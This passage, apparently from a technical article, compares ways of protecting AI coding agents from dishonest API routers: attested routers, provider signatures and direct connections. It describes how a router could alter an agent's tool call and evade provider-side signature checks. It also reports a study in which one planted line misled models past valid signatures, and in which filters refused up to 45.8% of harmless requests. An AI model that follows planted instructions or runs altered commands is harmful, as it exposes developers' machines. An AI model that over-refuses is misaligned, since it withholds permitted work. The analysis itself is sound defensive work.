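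Xie and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from physical signals or from traces that a program leaves in shared parts of the processor. Researchers have used such attacks to break other makers' enclaves. An operator that rents machines from Amazon has no physical access to them, which makes some of these attacks harder, but the user then has to trust Amazon to have built the isolation properly.

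AEGIS's guarantee extends only to the service it sends requests to. One of the three services that Xie and colleagues connected to it was OpenRouter, which is also a router and decrypts requests before passing them on. A user who wants proof that reaches the model has to check that the list of destinations contains only model providers. Xie and colleagues describe a version in which one attested router checks the next, but they have not built it.

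AEGIS would also limit the damage if an intruder broke into an honest company's gateway. An intruder who took over the machine could not read or rewrite the traffic without changing the measurement. They could still steal the provider keys, which are stored outside the enclave.

### The signatures providers already send

Some replies already carry a field called a signature, which is easily mistaken for the protection that sign-c offers. Google's *Thought signatures* describes an encrypted record of the model's reasoning that Gemini attaches to text or a tool call. The agent must return it unchanged with its next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. Gemini 3 returns an error if a required signature is missing, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. Anthropic attaches a similar field to Claude's reasoning, which lets its servers confirm that Claude produced the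 reasoning an agent sends back.

Only the provider can make this check. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the provider verifies the field with a message authentication code, and that by July 2026 no provider had published a detailed description. The same secret key creates and checks such a code, so if Google gave that key to its customers, any router with an account could forge the codes. A digital signature avoids this problem because the public key can check signatures but not create them.

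The provider also checks the signature too late, after the agent has run the command. If a router changes the lodash command and leaves Gemini's signature in place, the agent runs the altered command and then returns it with the signature in the next request. Even if the provider compared the command with the signature, the package would already be on the developer's machine. The router also handles that next request, so it can restore the original command before the provider sees it. When Gemini makes several calls in parallel, Google attaches a signature only to the first.

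No large provider seems to sign tool calls for its clients yet. Ansari's survey *Beyond Training*, dated September 10, 2026, found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock issues a certificate an outsider could use to verify an output. OpenAI can enforce the format of a tool call, and Amazon keeps audit logs, but neither signs individual calls. In October, Yao and colleagues still had to build the provider's certificate for VeriRouter themselves. The obstacle is hardly technical, since Anthropic's field already works across its own service, Amazon's and Google's. Ansari expects that other providers could copy the existing fields within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it, but notes that proof third parties could check would need a further specification.

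### Valid signatures on harmful calls

Neither signing nor AEGIS stops a call that planted text led the model to make, because the model really did produce it.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of signing in a related setting. One model read a user's request and listed its requirements, ordinary code signed the list, and other models then worked out a decision, which the code checked against the list. The tasks were synthetic, such as granting access or approving payments. When an intermediary weakened a requirement in transit, a system built on Qwen3-8B made a decision that broke the user's rules in 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists and in none with signed ones. Signing prevented these violations mainly by stopping the job, as the system refused to act in 97.9% of the attacked runs with signed lists.

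Chen and colleagues then planted one hostile line where the first model would read it, before anything was signed. The share of runs that ended in a decision that broke the user's rules rose sharply, although every signature was valid.

| Model | Without attack | With one planted line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every harmful run under attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. These are small models, and stronger ones may resist better, but the signature would not help them do so.

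Checks before signing stopped all the planted lines, but they also refused 45.8% of the harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Chen and colleagues took the checks' word lists from the same templates they used for the attacks, so a new attack would probably get past the checks more often.

Signatures also don't protect against a dishonest provider. Guan notes that if the signer is malicious, the proof shows only that this party signed. A signature also doesn't prove which model ran, because a host can sign the output of a cheaper one. The same weakness appears when one company controls both the router and the model's servers. For that case, Yao and colleagues suggest attestation or mathematical proofs of the model's computation. Some companies already run open-weight models in enclaves that the client can check before sending a prompt, but the client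 is then limited to the models those companies host. Ansari considers mathematical proofs currently impractical for frontier models because they take far too long to compute.

### Who would pay for it

Signing takes little computing time, but a provider also has to publish and protect keys, agree on a canonical form with other providers, and deal with the failures when honest routers break signatures. Customers of routers benefit most, but some routers resell access against the provider's rules, and the provider may not want to make that trade safer. A relay using stolen keys would also pass on valid signatures, so its customers would be protected against altered calls while the owners of the keys paid for the usage.

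Yao and colleagues expect providers to sign to protect their reputations, since a customer who receives poor answers from a fake GPT-6 Astra may blame OpenAI. This incentive is real and grows as relays sell more substituted models. It would be stronger if large business customers asked for signatures in their contracts. Resellers' customers can't do this because they have no contract with the provider.

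Attestation places the burden on routers. An honest operator can advertise proof of its honesty, which it cannot do today. In exchange, it gives up format conversion, prompt compression and anything else that requires changing the messages, at least for traffic that goes through the enclave. A dishonest operator has no reason to adopt attestation, so its customers are protected only if they refuse to use routers without it, and many people who buy access at a tenth of the official price will not refuse.

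### Connecting directly

The simplest alternative is to connect directly to the provider, without a router. TLS then ensures that the tool call comes from the provider, and no router operator can read the project. This works today without new software.

| | Direct connection | Signing, as in sign-c | Attested router, as in AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The user | Provider and user | Router's operator and user |
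| Router rewrites a tool call | There is no router | The shim rejects it | The operator cannot reach the call |
| Router's operator reads messages | There is no router | Yes, unless the body is encrypted too | No, only sizes, times and usage |
| Planted text misleads the model | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Added trust | None | The shim and its stored keys | The enclave's maker and the audited code |
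| What the user gives up | One account, discounts, access in some regions | Routers that alter tool calls | Routers that alter anything |

A proxy on the developer's own machine can do some of what people want from a router without a third party. It can translate between formats, keep the keys for two or three providers, and switch providers when one is down, though each provider then bills the developer separately. It cannot provide a discount, a means of payment the provider doesn't accept, or access from a region the provider doesn't serve.

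Signing and attestation would matter most in those cases. Someone who can fetch a provider's public key from its website can often send requests to the provider too, and would be using the router mainly for its price or its single bill. For an agent that runs shell commands, those benefits are rarely worth the risk while neither protection is widely available. A team can instead send its coding agents' requests straight to the provider and use the router for jobs without tools, such as summarising public documents, where an altered reply cannot run a command.
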